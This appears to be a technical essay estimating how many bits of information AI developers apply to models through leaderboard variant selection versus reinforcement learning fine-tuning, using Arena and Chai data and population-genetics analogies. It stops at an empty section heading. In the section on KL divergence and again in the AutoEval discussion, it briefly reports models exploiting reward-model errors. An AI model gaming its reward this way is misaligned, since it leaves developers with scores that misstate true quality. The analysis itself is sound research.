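The best count of the variants that large labs test comes from outsiders. Between January and March 2025, Singh and colleagues ran a script that started about 150 Chatbot Arena battles a day, asked the anonymous models who had trained them, and saved the answers from 5,864 battles. They traced 64 private models to ten organisations and couldn't trace another 14. Meta had 27 on the main board and 16 more on the board for models that read images. Google had 10, Amazon 7 and OpenAI 3.

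Asking a model who made it isn't fully reliable. Arena's own experimental routers, which pass each prompt to another model, were identified as OpenAI or Google models, and the researchers had to reassign them by name. The researchers also call their counts very conservative, mainly because they left out most of Arena's specialised boards. But they probably missed few of Meta's models on the main board. Of the 27 they found there, two were identified as Meta's only once and two exactly twice. Ecologists estimate how many species a survey missed by squaring the number seen once and dividing by twice the number seen twice. Here that gives 4/4, or one missing model. The method tends to underestimate, but the result doesn't suggest that dozens were missed.

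Arena gave roughly similar figures in its reply to the paper. It wrote that it had tested 9 unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025, two to three times as many as for xAI or OpenAI, which implies 3 to 5 for each.

Some of these models may never have been candidates for release. A developer collects the prompts that visitors send to its variants, so a lab that wants training data has a reason to enter variants it doesn't intend to release. When Singh and colleagues went from one variant to three, their share of Arena's prompts rose from 5.9% to 19.4%.

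LMArena's *Celebrating Community Impact* (2025) reports over 300 pre-release tests across all developers by 27 April 2025. LMArena began these tests in March 2024, so the rate was about 260 a year.

Chai Research, which makes the chat-companion app Chai, tests far more. Its founder, William Beauchamp, said in an early 2025 interview (Latent Space's *Outlasting Noam Shazeer, crowdsourcing Chat + AI with >1.4m DAU*) that his team gets through "minimum 100 LLMs a week", up from three a week or five a month, and that Chai evaluates 20 to 50 models a day. The daily figure works out at 140 to 350 a week and presumably includes models submitted by outside developers. The increase came from faster feedback. Chai used to wait 30 days to see how many users a variant retained, but now shows each model to about 5,000 users, who rate it, and has a ranking in about three hours. Chai Research's *Chaiverse*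 (2024) reports an older count of 1,211 models submitted in the platform's first nine months, or about 30 a week.

| Who tested | Period | Variants | Ceiling if all competed at once |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, on Arena | January–March 2025 | 3 | 1.6 bits |
| Amazon, on Arena | January–March 2025 | 7 | 2.8 bits |
| Google, on Arena | January–March 2025 | 10 | 3.3 bits |
| Meta, main Arena board | January–March 2025 | 27 | 4.8 bits |
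| Meta, with the vision board | January–March 2025 | 43 | 5.4 bits |
| All developers on Arena | March 2024–April 2025 | over 300 | 8.2 bits |
| Outside developers on Chai | April 2023–January 2024 | 1,211 | 10.2 bits |
| Chai Research | one year at 100 a week | 5,200 | 12.3 bits |

### Screening became cheaper in 2026

There doesn't seem to be a public count of variants tested in 2026, but we can estimate how many Arena could test. When LMArena launched its paid evaluation service in September 2025, it was collecting over 2 million votes a month. Under Arena's policy, at least 20% of battles are between public models only, and the rest can include one private variant each. That leaves up to 1.6 million votes a month for private variants. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, a 2026 paper, reports a median of 3,464 votes per model at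 launch, so 3,000 votes is realistic for one test. Arena could therefore test about 6,400 variants a year, 25 times the rate of 2024 and early 2025.

The paid service charges by the number of battles, votes and prompts a customer uses, according to the research firm Sacra. Arena doesn't publish a price per variant. Dividing its annualised revenue of $100 million by the number of variants gives about $16,000 each for 6,400 variants, or about $390,000 each for 260. The first figure is probably closer, but a large developer could afford to test a few dozen variants at either price. The service also commits to delivery dates, which makes successive rounds easier to schedule.

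Other sites sell smaller tests. Design Arena, which ranks models on websites, images and other visual work, needs only about 200 comparisons per model, according to Sacra. The formula for Arena scores gives a standard error of about 25 points for 200 votes. If the variants' true scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, only 14% of the variance in their measured scores comes from real differences between them.

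The bigger change is automatic scoring. On 30 July 2026 Arena introduced AutoEval, which replaces voters with a reward model trained on millions of past votes. The model being tested answers prompts that visitors have already sent, and the reward model compares its answers with those of other models to produce a ranking in under an hour. In Arena's test on more than 40 models, AutoEval identified the better of two models over 90% of the time when their true scores were more than 10 points apart, and every time when they were more than 15 points apart. An accuracy of 90% at a gap of exactly 10 points would match the accuracy of about 4,000 human votes per model. The real equivalent is probably lower, because the test included larger gaps, but likely still in the thousands.

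Arena suggests using AutoEval to shortlist variants from a large pool before paying for live votes. The number of variants screened then depends mostly on how many a developer can afford to train. But the mistakes of AutoEval's reward model don't average out, so a developer who screens 1,000 variants this way also selects for whatever the reward model scores too highly.

### Why rough counts are good enough for one round

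A tenfold error in the number of variants changes the ceiling on selection by log2 10, or 3.3 bits. If Meta had privately tested 270 variants instead of 27, the ceiling would be 8.1 bits instead of 4.8, and the expected gain under perfect measurement would rise from 2.0 to 2.8 standard deviations of true quality. If Chai screened 350 models a week instead of 100, the ceiling for a year's models, treated as a single pool, would rise from 12.3 bits to 14.2.

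Without these counts, Yang and Chen instead calculate how many hidden variants a developer could have tested before its published lead stops being evidence that it is really ahead. That number depends heavily on how similar the variants are, which is also secret, but similarity doesn't change the ceiling.

An error in the number of rounds is more serious, because the total is proportional to it.

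### One pool or many rounds

Suppose a developer makes 5,200 variants in a year. If they all start from the same model and compete in one pool, choosing the winner applies at most 12.3 bits of selection. If the developer instead makes 100 variants a week and builds each week's variants from the previous week's winner, each week applies up to 6.64 bits, and 52 weeks apply up to 345 bits.

Both plans test 5,200 variants, but the second chooses among many more possible results. Any of 100 variants could win the first week, and each would have led to a different 100 in the second. Over the year there are 100^52 possible lineages, and the developer picks one without building most of the others.

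| Rounds in the year | Variants per round | Ceiling |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 5,200 | 12.3 bits |
| 12 | 433 | 105 bits |
| 52 | 100 | 345 bits |
| 520 | 10 | 1,727 bits |
| 2,600 | 2 | 2,600 bits |

The last row would require a round every 3.4 hours. Chai can score models about that fast, but making new variants from each winner would take longer.

Rounds help most when voters like several rare traits. If there are ten such traits, and each turns up independently in one new variant in 100, the chance that a variant in a single pool has all ten is 1 in 10^20, so the developer will never see one. In weekly rounds of 100 new variants, each batch has a 63% chance of containing any particular trait, and it almost certainly contains at least one missing trait while several are still missing. If each winner passes on its traits and voters select one new trait at a time, the developer collects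 all ten in about 11 weeks on average.

Rounds have no such advantage for a single rare trait. If one variant in 1,000 has the trait, a developer who screens 5,200 variants has a 99% chance of finding it at least once with either plan.

### Inheritance

Bits from different rounds add up in the final model only if later variants inherit what won earlier. A developer can measure this by comparing the lineage with one that has the same training, data and schedule, but in which each winner is picked at random. Training improves both lineages, and the difference between them is the effect of selection. This comparison matters for Chai, where Beauchamp credits the faster feedback with helping his team perfect fine-tuning, prompts and reward models. Much of the app's improvement therefore came from better training.

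In the earlier example of 27 variants with 3,000 votes each and a true spread of 10 points, one round gains 17 points and applies at least 2.1 bits. Suppose there are six rounds, and each new batch is centred on the last winner. If winners were chosen at random, the lineage would move up or down with a standard deviation of 10 points a round, or 10 × √6 = 24 points over six rounds. Selection puts it 101 points ahead, or 4.1 standard deviations. Half the square of that is 8.6 nats, or 12.4 bits, which is exactly six times the unrounded minimum for one round.

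If each batch keeps only half of the last winner's lead, the six rounds gain 33 points instead of 101, and at least 6 bits remain visible in the last model. If the batches keep none of it, the last model reflects only the last round's 17 points and 2.1 bits. The earlier choices still affected the models people used during the year, until the developer replaced those models.

Variants can inherit from a winner in several ways, the most direct being to continue training the winner's weights. A developer can also apply the winner's recipe to a new pretrained model, which should preserve the traits that the recipe causes but lose those that came from a lucky random seed. At Chai, outside developers build on their own earlier submissions. Beauchamp described how their first submission almost always scores badly and several more bring no improvement, until they find something that works and build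 on it. Chai's 100 models a week therefore belong to many separate lineages, and no single lineage receives anything like 345 bits a year.

### What population genetics adds

Biologists have asked the same question about evolution. Frank (2012), in *Natural selection. V. How to read the fundamental equations of evolutionary change*, describes selection as the way a population accumulates information about its environment. *Selection As Noisy Channel*, a blog post by Fruit of Preterition, derives two results from this field that are useful here.

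The first is J. B. S. Haldane's cost of selection, from 1957. Suppose a share p of a population carries a gene variant that raises fitness by a small fraction s. The population's average fitness is then about s(1−p) below what it would be if everyone carried the variant. In each generation, selection raises p by about s × p(1−p). A small increase dp therefore takes dp / (s × p(1−p)) generations, and the shortfall over that time is dp/p. Adding this up from the starting share p₀ to 1 gives

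cost = −ln p₀ nats = log2(1/p₀) bits

The total cost of selection depends only on how rare the variant was at the start, not on its advantage s, because stronger selection has a higher cost per generation but takes fewer generations. As *The contribution of statistical physics to evolutionary biology* (2011) notes, Motoo Kimura recognised that this total cost equals the information gained by fixing the variant.

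Making a trait certain in an AI model takes 1 bit of selection if half of the variants already have it, and about 10 bits if one in 1,000 does. The total is the same whether voters like the trait a little or a lot, but a weaker preference takes more rounds to reach it.

*How can we measure the information created by natural selection?* (2025) contains an objection to Kimura's measure. If there are only two possible types, finding out which one took over can't give more than 1 bit, but the formula gives 10 when the winner began at one in 1,000. Both numbers are correct, because 10 bits applies when the rare type wins, while 1 bit is the maximum average over all possible outcomes. The two figures for a strict release gate differ for the same reason.

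The second result is a limit on speed. Every generation is a finite sample of the one before, so luck shifts the frequencies of genes as well as selection. Fruit of Preterition treats this as a noisy communication channel, with selection as the signal and luck as the noise. The information that gets through in one generation is at most

½ ln(1 + signal-to-noise ratio) nats

The ratio is roughly the effective population size times the variance of log fitness. With 10,000 individuals and a standard deviation of 1% in fitness, the ratio is 1 and the limit is half a bit per generation. The formula is approximate and works best for genes at intermediate frequencies.

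On a leaderboard, the signal is the variance in true quality and the noise is the squared standard error. With a spread of 10 points and 3,000 votes, the signal-to-noise ratio is 2.5, and each variant's score carries 0.9 bits about its quality. The scores of 27 variants carry 24 bits in total, but choosing one of them can use at most 4.8. With a spread of 3 points, the scores carry only 3.9 bits in total, so noise alone lowers the limit below 4.8. The selection on true quality is even smaller, about 0.5 bits.

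Biologists disagree about how fast evolution can go. Kimura's limit is one bit per generation, where a generation is the time the population takes to double, so half of the offspring can survive. Worden (2022), in *A Speed Limit for Evolution*, defends a similar limit against the physicist David MacKay, who found a much higher one for species that reproduce sexually. Worden agrees with MacKay that both results depend on the choice of model, but considers it absurdly unrealistic to assume, as MacKay does, that the effects of genes on fitness simply add up. The equivalent limit for AI developers is log2 N bits per round, because they keep one variant in N instead of one in two.

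### Where the analogy breaks

A population can spread Haldane's cost of selection over many generations. The share of individuals with a rare gene can go from 0.1% to 0.2% to 0.4%, at one bit per doubling. A lineage of models has a single winner in each round, which either has the trait or doesn't. Ten rounds of two variants can apply at most 10 bits of selection, but they would almost never produce a winner with a trait that one variant in 1,000 has. The developer tests only 20 variants, and there is a 2% chance that any of them has the trait.

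A single winner also passes on all its traits, including quirks that no voter noticed, which biologists call hitchhiking. In a noisy round, most of the bits that identify the winner come from luck, and those bits fix random quirks instead of popular ones. Chai partly avoids this by keeping several winners. It may send half of the requests to a model that users find clever and half to one they find funny. Chai Research reports that combining the best submitted models raised engagement after 30 days by 40% over its own models. With two winners from 100 variants, the maximum selection for the model behind any one reply falls from 6.6 bits to 5.6.

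Developers design their variants and can learn from the ones that lose, whereas mutations are random. Suppose 100 variants differ in ten on-off training settings. The scores may show whether each setting should be on or off, and the developer can then build a model with all ten set correctly, even if no variant in the batch had that combination. That selects one recipe out of 1,024, which is up to 10 bits, while picking the best of the 100 variants gives at most 6.6. Sexual reproduction also combines traits from different parents, but in a far less directed way. The yearly totals below count only the choice of a winner.

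Developers regularly start again from a new pretrained model and keep only their notes on what worked, so some of the next selection goes into recovering traits that the previous lineage already had. A species can't discard its genome this way, but evolution has a milder version of the problem because, as Fruit of Preterition points out, most selection only removes harmful new mutations.

### Totals for a year

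The three cases below describe one developer's main model. The middle case assumes six releases a year. In spring 2026 the analysis firm SemiAnalysis wrote that every week for three months, at least one major lab had released a new coding model. If five to ten labs shared those releases, each would make 5 to 10 a year at that rate. The high case uses Chai's numbers but assumes all the variants belong to one lineage.

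| | Low | Middle | High |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leaderboard rounds | 2 | 6 | 52 |
| Variants per round | 5 | 27 | 100 |
| Votes per variant | 1,000 | 3,000 | 5,000 |
| Spread of true quality | 3 points | 10 points | 10 points |
| A/B release gates | 4 | 24 | none |
| Power of each A/B test | 20% | 80% | – |
| **Ceiling** | 9 bits | 53 bits | 345 bits |
| **After noise** | 0.3 bits | 19 bits | about 200 bits |

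Each gate counts as 1 bit before noise. After noise, it counts as 0.03 bits in the low case and 0.25 bits in the middle case, which are the values for changes that succeed 10% of the time. The numbers of gates are guesses. All three cases also assume that variants are independent draws, quality and noise are normally distributed, votes never tie, the spread stays the same all year, and every batch fully inherits from the last winner.

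In the middle case, 13 of the 19 bits favour whatever wins votes, and 6 favour whatever the A/B tests measure. If the spread were 3 points instead of 10, the total would fall to about 9 bits.

The high case can't be right as it stands. Each round would gain about 22 points, so 52 rounds would gain about 1,170, and the December model would win more than 99.8% of its votes against the January model even without any improvement from training. Either the variants differ much less than assumed, or most of each lead disappears before the next round. A gain of 100 points from selection over the year would still be large, and is about what the middle case implies. With the same rounds and votes, that gain would imply a spread of only about 2 points among the variants and a total of about 35 bits after noise.

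Switching to a new pretrained model reduces how much of the year's selection remains in December. If the developer in the middle case switches in July and carries nothing over, the model in use in December reflects only the second half of the year's selection, which has a ceiling of 26 bits and comes to about 10 after noise. Doubling the number of variants in every round would recover little of this loss, since it would add only 6 bits to the ceiling in the middle case, while doubling the number of leaderboard rounds would add 29.

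## How many bits reinforcement learning fine-tuning receives

One run of reinforcement learning with pass-or-fail rewards can receive from tens of thousands to several million bits, far more than a developer gets from a year of choosing between variants. The trained model needs to keep far fewer. In one experiment with a maths model, about 200 bits were enough for most of the improvement.

### From a reward to new weights

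In each step of reinforcement learning fine-tuning, the model writes several responses, often between 4 and 32, to a prompt such as a maths problem. A grader gives each response a reward, for example 1 if the final answer matches the answer key and 0 if it doesn't. The training program then changes the model's weights to make the better responses more likely and the worse ones less likely. The updated model answers the next prompts.

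Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret*, a 2025 post by John Schulman, explains why each reward adds so little information. In the usual method, the change in the weights from one response is proportional to

(reward − average reward for that prompt) × ∇ log P(response)

The last factor is a list of numbers, one for each weight, giving the direction in which the response's probability rises fastest. It can have billions of entries, but it depends only on the current weights and the response, so an observer could calculate it before the grader scores the response. The reward affects only the first factor, which is a single number.

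A pass-or-fail reward therefore contributes at most one bit. As with a release gate, the average depends on the pass rate p:

H(p) = −p log2 p − (1−p) log2(1−p)

A pass/fail reward carries 1 bit at a pass rate of 50%, 0.47 bits at 10% and 0.08 bits at 1%. Using the average pass rate across prompts can overstate this figure. If the model passes half of the prompts 99% of the time and the other half 1% of the time, the average is 50%, but each reward carries only 0.08 bits once it is known which prompts are easy.

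### The 320,000-bit example

Thinking Machines trained Llama-3.1-8B on about 10,000 problems from MATH, a set of competition questions, with 32 responses to each. At one bit per response, the run received at most 320,000 bits.

| Pass rate | Bits per response | Ceiling for 320,000 responses | Chance that all 32 responses get the same reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 1 | 320,000 bits | almost 0 |
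| 10% | 0.47 | 150,000 bits | 3% |
| 1% | 0.08 | 26,000 bits | 72% |

The last column matters because the update uses the difference between each response's reward and the average reward for its prompt. If all 32 responses fail, every difference is zero and the weights don't change, so a model that never passes learns nothing, however long it trains.

Larger runs receive more bits. According to Thinking Machines, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model from 2025, trained for 10,400 steps with 32 questions per step and 16 responses per question. That makes 5.3 million responses and a ceiling of 5.3 million bits, 17 times the ceiling for the MATH run.

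These ceilings are probably several times too high, because rewards for the same problem carry overlapping information. *sft v rl* (2025), a blog post, proves a tighter limit for questions with one right answer. Suppose the responses to a problem contain M different final answers. Either one of the M is right or none is, so the grader can produce only M + 1 patterns of rewards, which carry at most log2(M + 1) bits. With 32 responses, the limit is about 5 bits per problem instead of 32, and the ceiling for the MATH run falls to about 50,000 bits. If all of R1-Zero's questions had a single right answer, its ceiling would fall to about 1.4 million bits.

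Repeating the same problems gets around this limit only briefly. Once the rewards have revealed the answer to a problem, an observer can predict every later reward on it. If the answers to 10,000 problems are all whole numbers below 1,000, the answer key holds at most 100,000 bits, and the rewards can't provide more than that, however many responses the model generates.

*sft v rl* summarises the debate among researchers that Schulman's estimate started. Rishabh Agarwal objected that a success the model achieves once in a million attempts should change the weights more than one it achieves once in ten. The entropy formula is consistent with this, because the rare success carries 20 bits when it happens, even though the average over all attempts is about 0.00002 bits.

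Susan Zhang pointed out that the limit comes from giving one pass-or-fail reward per response, which reinforcement learning doesn't require. A reward with three levels can carry 1.6 bits, and a separate pass-or-fail reward for every token (a word or piece of a word) could carry as many bits as the response has tokens.

### The comparison with pretraining

Even 5.3 million bits are very few compared with what a model receives in pretraining, when it learns to predict the next token in trillions of tokens of text. Toby Ord calculated the difference in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025). Identifying one token from a vocabulary of 50,000 to 100,000 takes about 16 bits. This falls to about 11 bits if the model accounts for how common each token is, and to about 3 if it also makes good use of the preceding text.

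A reward arrives only at the end of a response. Reasoning models in 2025 often wrote more than 10,000 tokens per problem, so reinforcement learning gave them less than 0.0001 bits per token. Ord guessed that agents on longer tasks use a million tokens per attempt, which would give them less than a millionth of a bit per token. Pretraining on 10 trillion tokens at 3 bits each supplies 30 trillion bits, more than 5 million times the most that R1-Zero could have received from reinforcement learning.

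To check the figure of 3 bits, Ord estimated that GPT-4 has a trillion weights of about 30 bits each and trained on 10 trillion tokens, which leaves room for 3 bits per token. This assumes that a model can fill its weights with information, but the evidence suggests that it can't. Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, trained small models on random tokens, which a model can predict only by memorising them. When all the weights could change, the models stored about 4 bits per weight. At that rate GPT-4 could store only about 4 trillion bits, or 0.4 bits per token, so pretraining also supplies far more information than a model can store. But 4 trillion bits is still about 750,000 times R1-Zero's ceiling.

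Reinforcement learning is least efficient when the model is bad at the task. Suppose the right answer is a single token that the model produces once in 100,000 attempts. Reading the answer in a text would supply 16.6 bits, while an attempt scored with a reward would supply 0.0002 bits on average, or about 180 bits over a million attempts. In practice, pretraining has to raise the pass rate to a reasonable level before rewards are much use.

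Ord adds that these are upper limits on what a model could learn, and that some information is more useful than other information. Whether an attempt succeeded is nearly always relevant to the task, while the exact wording of a hasty forum comment is of very little use. Ord's best guess is that reinforcement learning produces great skill at the tasks it trains on, but less of the broad ability that came from pretraining.

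The main reply to the argument from inefficiency is that every reward is about success at the task, whereas most of the bits in a text are about its wording. A model that learns from written solutions has to learn the author's phrasing along with the method, and nothing in the text marks which is which. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) explains that rewards separate the two because, over many responses to the same problem, the features that lead to right answers repeatedly coincide with high rewards, while the effects of irrelevant features cancel out.

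This would explain why reinforcement learning often works quickly. It also implies that it works only when the model can already almost do the task. A model can learn to use skills it already has from a few thousand well-aimed bits, but it couldn't learn a language from them. The reply and Ord's calculation are compatible, because the number of bits a model receives doesn't determine how many a task needs.

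### How few bits an improvement needs

Researchers can find an upper limit on how much information a task needs by restricting how much training can change the model. A common method is LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small added set, called an adapter, whose size depends on its rank. Thinking Machines found that even rank 1, the smallest setting, matched full fine-tuning in reinforcement learning on maths problems. For Llama-3.1-8B, a rank-1 adapter has about 3 million weights. Tan and colleagues found that rank-1 adapters on two Qwen models stored 2.0 to 2.5 bits per weight, and at that rate the Llama adapter could hold at least 6 million bits. That is more than R1-Zero's ceiling, so the Thinking Machines result is consistent with Schulman's count but doesn't test it.

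Morris and colleagues went much further with a method called TinyLoRA. It fixes a set of random directions in which the weights can move and trains only a few numbers that set how far they move in each direction. Many layers can share the same numbers. With 13 numbers of 16 bits each, the trained model is the original plus 208 bits, so the final weights can't reflect more than 208 bits of the rewards, however many the run receives.

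The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on GSM8K, a set of 7,500 primary-school maths problems. They went through the set three times with four responses per problem each time, which gave 90,000 rewards. Accuracy was 76% before training. Training a single parameter added about 4 percentage points, training 13 raised accuracy to 91%, and training 120 raised it to 95%.

Supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate written solutions, reached only 83% with 13 trained numbers and 84% with 120. It needed 100 to 1,000 times as many trained numbers as reinforcement learning to match its performance, which supports the argument that written solutions contain many bits irrelevant to the task.

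It is unclear how much of the 15-point gain on GSM8K comes from better reasoning. Another table in the same paper takes its baseline from earlier work, and there the untrained model already scores 88.2% on GSM8K, while the version with 13 trained numbers scores 91.8%. Differences in prompts or in how the program reads the answer could explain the higher baseline, and some of the 15-point gain may come from learning the expected format.

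The results on harder problems are better evidence. They come from training on 8,523 problems, with eight responses to each and three passes, and the scores are averages over six maths benchmarks.

| Trained numbers | Size at 16 bits each | Average score | Share of the full gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 40.3% | – |
| 13 | 208 bits | 50.1% | 66% |
| 196 | 3,136 bits | 53.2% | 87% |
| 392 | 6,272 bits | 54.4% | 95% |
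| 7.6 billion (all weights) | 122 billion bits | 55.2% | 100% |

These runs received about 205,000 rewards. Two thirds of the gain needed at most 208 bits, or about 0.1% of the ceiling on reward bits. The training still needed many rewards, because the method can find the right bits only by trying many responses.

An ordinary run probably leaves far more than 208 bits of feedback in the weights, because nothing limits it to that amount. The experiment shows only that 208 bits are enough for the improvement. The minimum could be lower, since the model might do as well with the 13 numbers rounded off.

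Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already has the knowledge it needs and that training mostly changes its style, such as by making it write longer solutions. The results fit this explanation. Larger models needed fewer trained parameters than smaller ones to approach their best scores. Llama models needed about ten times as many as Qwen models, which may have seen similar problems in pretraining. With fewer than five trained parameters, Llama barely improved.

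That experiment covered only maths. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports a related method tested on maths, programming, general knowledge and database queries. Zhu, Alur and Kang first trained a teacher for each subject by reinforcement learning on Qwen3.5-4B with a normal adapter. Each run took 200 steps, with 64 prompts per step and eight responses per prompt, for a total of 102,400 rewards. They then trained a student with a TinyLoRA adapter to imitate each teacher, and rounded each number in the student's adapter to one of five levels, which takes 2.3 bits per number. The students kept 84% to 97% of their teachers' accuracy.

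The paper's main result is a guarantee about new questions. A model that reflects few bits of its training data can't have memorised much of it, so its accuracy on new questions should be close to its accuracy in training. If the adapter takes C bits to write down and the training set has m questions, the gap between the two is, with high probability, at most about

√(C ln 2 / 2m)

Zhu and colleagues report that this part of the gap was 7 to 8 percentage points for every subject except database queries. With training sets of about 440,000 to 500,000 questions, this implies adapters of roughly 6,000 to 9,000 bits.

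The students learned from a signal on every token rather than from rewards, so the result puts an upper limit on the bits needed for the finished skill but doesn't show that rewards alone could have produced the skill in so compact a form. Training the tiny adapters directly by reinforcement learning lowered the guaranteed accuracy by 15% on average.

### What the model remembers of its examples

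A model can also use its training signal to memorise particular examples. Tan and colleagues measured this by training the same adapter on Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, once with supervised fine-tuning and once with reinforcement learning. Each run made three passes over 2,000 three-digit addition problems. Reinforcement learning used eight responses per problem on each pass, so it received 48,000 rewards. Both methods raised accuracy from 77% to about 94%.

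The researchers then used each model's predictions to encode the right answers to the training problems and to 2,000 unseen problems, and compared how many bits each set took. The difference shows how much the model stored about its particular examples rather than addition in general. After correcting for chance differences between the two sets, it was about 193 bits for supervised fine-tuning and 57 for reinforcement learning. The model trained with reinforcement learning therefore kept very little about individual problems from its 48,000 rewards. The 57 bits don't include its general improvement in addition, so they don't measure the total amount of feedback in the weights.

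In another test, the researchers hid secrets in the training data, such as a random two-digit code that the model could learn only from the training answers. Supervised fine-tuning stored 92% of the bits in these codes, while reinforcement learning stored none. A reward can strengthen only something the model has already produced, and the model rarely produced the right code. It made 1,536 attempts at a code that appeared 64 times in the training data, but at most 10 attempts on any such code were right. It never guessed any of the eight-digit secrets.

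### How far the responses move

Researchers measure how much training has changed a model's behaviour with the KL divergence between the responses of the trained model and those of the starting model, which is different from counting bits in the weights. Gao, Schulman and Hilton used this measure in a 2022 paper on reward models. They found that as training moves a model further from its starting point, its true quality rises and then falls, because the model begins to exploit the reward model's errors. Meta's character model V12, which scored well with the reward model but not with users, is a later example of the same problem.

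The two measures can differ greatly. Suppose a single setting decides whether a model answers in French, and the starting model does so one time in a thousand. Switching the setting on is a choice of one bit, but it moves the responses to each prompt by about 10 bits.

*Retaining by Doing* (2025) reports measured values for two small models trained on instruction following (IFEval), exam questions (MMLU) and number puzzles (Countdown). The values are presumably in nats, since most software uses natural logarithms.

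| Task | Llama 1B, reinforcement learning | Llama 1B, supervised | Qwen 1.5B, reinforcement learning | Qwen 1.5B, supervised |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IFEval | 2.6 | 61.1 | 1.5 | 47.8 |
| MMLU | 4.1 | 48.4 | 0.4 | 9.2 |
| Countdown | 70.6 | 1,254.7 | 34.9 | 846.6 |

These divergences are measured from the starting model to the trained one, the opposite direction from the shift used for variants. Measured this way, keeping the best of N responses to every prompt gives a divergence of N − 1 − ln N nats. Reinforcement learning on IFEval and MMLU therefore moved the models about as far as keeping the best of 2 to 7 responses would. On Countdown, it moved Qwen as far as keeping the best of 40 would, and Llama as far as keeping the best of 76 would.

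More rewards didn't move the models further. The Countdown runs received about 100,000 rewards, with five responses per prompt and two passes, and the IFEval runs received about 130,000. The Countdown runs still moved the models more than 20 times as far. Divergence adds up over the tokens of a response, so longer written reasoning on Countdown may explain part of the difference.

Supervised fine-tuning moved the models 12 to 32 times as far as reinforcement learning on the same task. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) attributes this difference to the source of the responses. Reinforcement learning reweights responses that the model already gives fairly often, so it tends to find a solution near the starting point, even when the task has many others. Supervised fine-tuning pulls the model toward whatever solutions its teachers wrote.

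The runs in the table included an explicit penalty for moving away from the starting model, as some training setups do. This penalty doesn't seem to be the main reason that reinforcement learning preserves old skills. Shenfeld and colleagues used no penalty and still found that reinforcement learning damaged old skills much less than supervised fine-tuning did. When *Retaining by Doing* removed the penalty, the trade-off between new and old skills stayed about the same in most cases.

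Shenfeld and colleagues also found that the KL divergence on the new task predicts how much a model forgets about other tasks. The divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image-recognition experiment and 71% in language models. In the image experiment, they could calculate which correct labels would move the model least, and supervised training on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning.

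*Retaining by Doing* found a weaker link, with a correlation of 0.52 between divergence and forgetting. On MMLU, for example, the Llama model forgot more after training on its own correct answers than after training on another model's, although its responses had diverged less.

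## The two set side by side

A small reinforcement learning run can receive about 67,000 times as many bits of feedback as one leaderboard choice, and a large run more than a million times as many. The ratios fall to about 6,000 and 100,000 when the runs are compared with a year of choices that build on one another.

| | Feedback | Ceiling | Best estimate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One A/B release gate | 1 test | 1 bit | 0.25 bits |
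| One leaderboard choice | 81,000 votes on 27 variants | 4.8 bits | 2.2 bits |
| A year of A/B gates | 24 tests | 24 bits | 6 bits |
| A year of leaderboard choices | 486,000 votes in 6 rounds | 29 bits | 13 bits |
| Small reinforcement learning run | 320,000 rewards | 320,000 bits | 10,000–50,000 bits |
| Large reinforcement learning run | 5.3 million rewards | 5.3 million bits | 0.3–1.4 million bits |

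Every row measures how far the feedback narrows down which weights the developer deploys. The selection rows use the middle case from the yearly totals and exclude bits that come from luck. The small run is Thinking Machines' run on MATH problems, and the large run is DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Their estimates assume that each problem yields at least 1 bit and at most what its responses can reveal about a single right answer (5 bits for 32 responses, 4 bits for 16). The training algorithm may keep less than that.

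If we use the estimates instead of the ceilings, the small run receives 5,000 to 23,000 times as many bits as one leaderboard choice, and 500 to 2,600 times as many as a year of choices and gates.

The size of the training run and the number of rounds affect these ratios most. Going from the small run to the large one multiplies the ceiling by 17. If the developer ran 52 inherited rounds of 100 variants a year instead of 6 rounds of 27, the small run's ratio for the year would fall from about 6,000 to 900. The number of variants matters much less. Testing 270 instead of 27 lowers the ratio for a single choice from 67,000 to 40,000. If the variants' true scores had a spread of 3 Arena points instead of 10, a choice would apply about 0.5 bits instead of 2.2, and the ratio of the estimates would be four times as large.

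Comparing a year of selection with a single training run also understates the gap between them. A developer who releases six models a year probably trains each one with rewards. Six runs as large as R1-Zero's could receive 32 million bits, about 600,000 times the most that selection could provide in a year.

### The same votes as a choice and as labels

Testing 27 variants with 3,000 votes each takes 81,000 votes, which the developer uses to make a choice that supplies at most 4.8 bits of selection, or 0.00006 bits per vote. Most of the information is lost when Arena turns votes into scores. A vote records which of two answers a person preferred for a particular prompt, but the score reflects only how often the variant won and against whom. With a spread of 10 points, the 27 scores together carry about 24 bits of information about the variants' quality.

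If the developer trained on the votes instead, they could carry up to 81,000 bits, or 17,000 times as many, because each vote would show which of two answers to make more likely. (This counts one bit per vote. Arena's four buttons allow up to two.)

Careless voting lowers the figure. In the sample that Chiang and colleagues rechecked, ordinary voters agreed with experts 73% to 83% of the time. If an expert is equally likely to prefer either answer, each vote carries 0.16 to 0.34 bits about which one the expert would prefer, and the 81,000 votes together would carry 13,000 to 28,000 bits.

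Developers often train a reward model on votes and use it to grade new responses. The reward model can produce millions of rewards, but they contain no more information about what these voters like than the votes did, so the 81,000-bit limit still applies.

Training on Arena's data can have a much larger effect than using it to choose among variants. Singh and colleagues trained models on about 166,000 examples each. Raising the share of Arena data from zero to 70% improved results on ArenaHard by the equivalent of about 200 Arena points, compared with 17 points for choosing the best of 27 variants. The comparison is rough, because GPT-4o judged the answers and the examples contained whole conversations, which hold far more information than votes. Some of the gain may also come from familiar prompts, since 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 were repeated word for word in January. On MMLU,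 a general knowledge test, the model with the most Arena data scored slightly lower than the one with none.

Votes can also make poor labels. In *CHARM* (2025), researchers fine-tuned an existing reward model on about 55,000 Arena battles. The reward model's score on RM-Bench, a test for reward models, fell substantially, and it still overrated certain models' answers. The researchers attribute this to the data containing too few battles involving those models.

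### Is a release gate a step of reinforcement learning?

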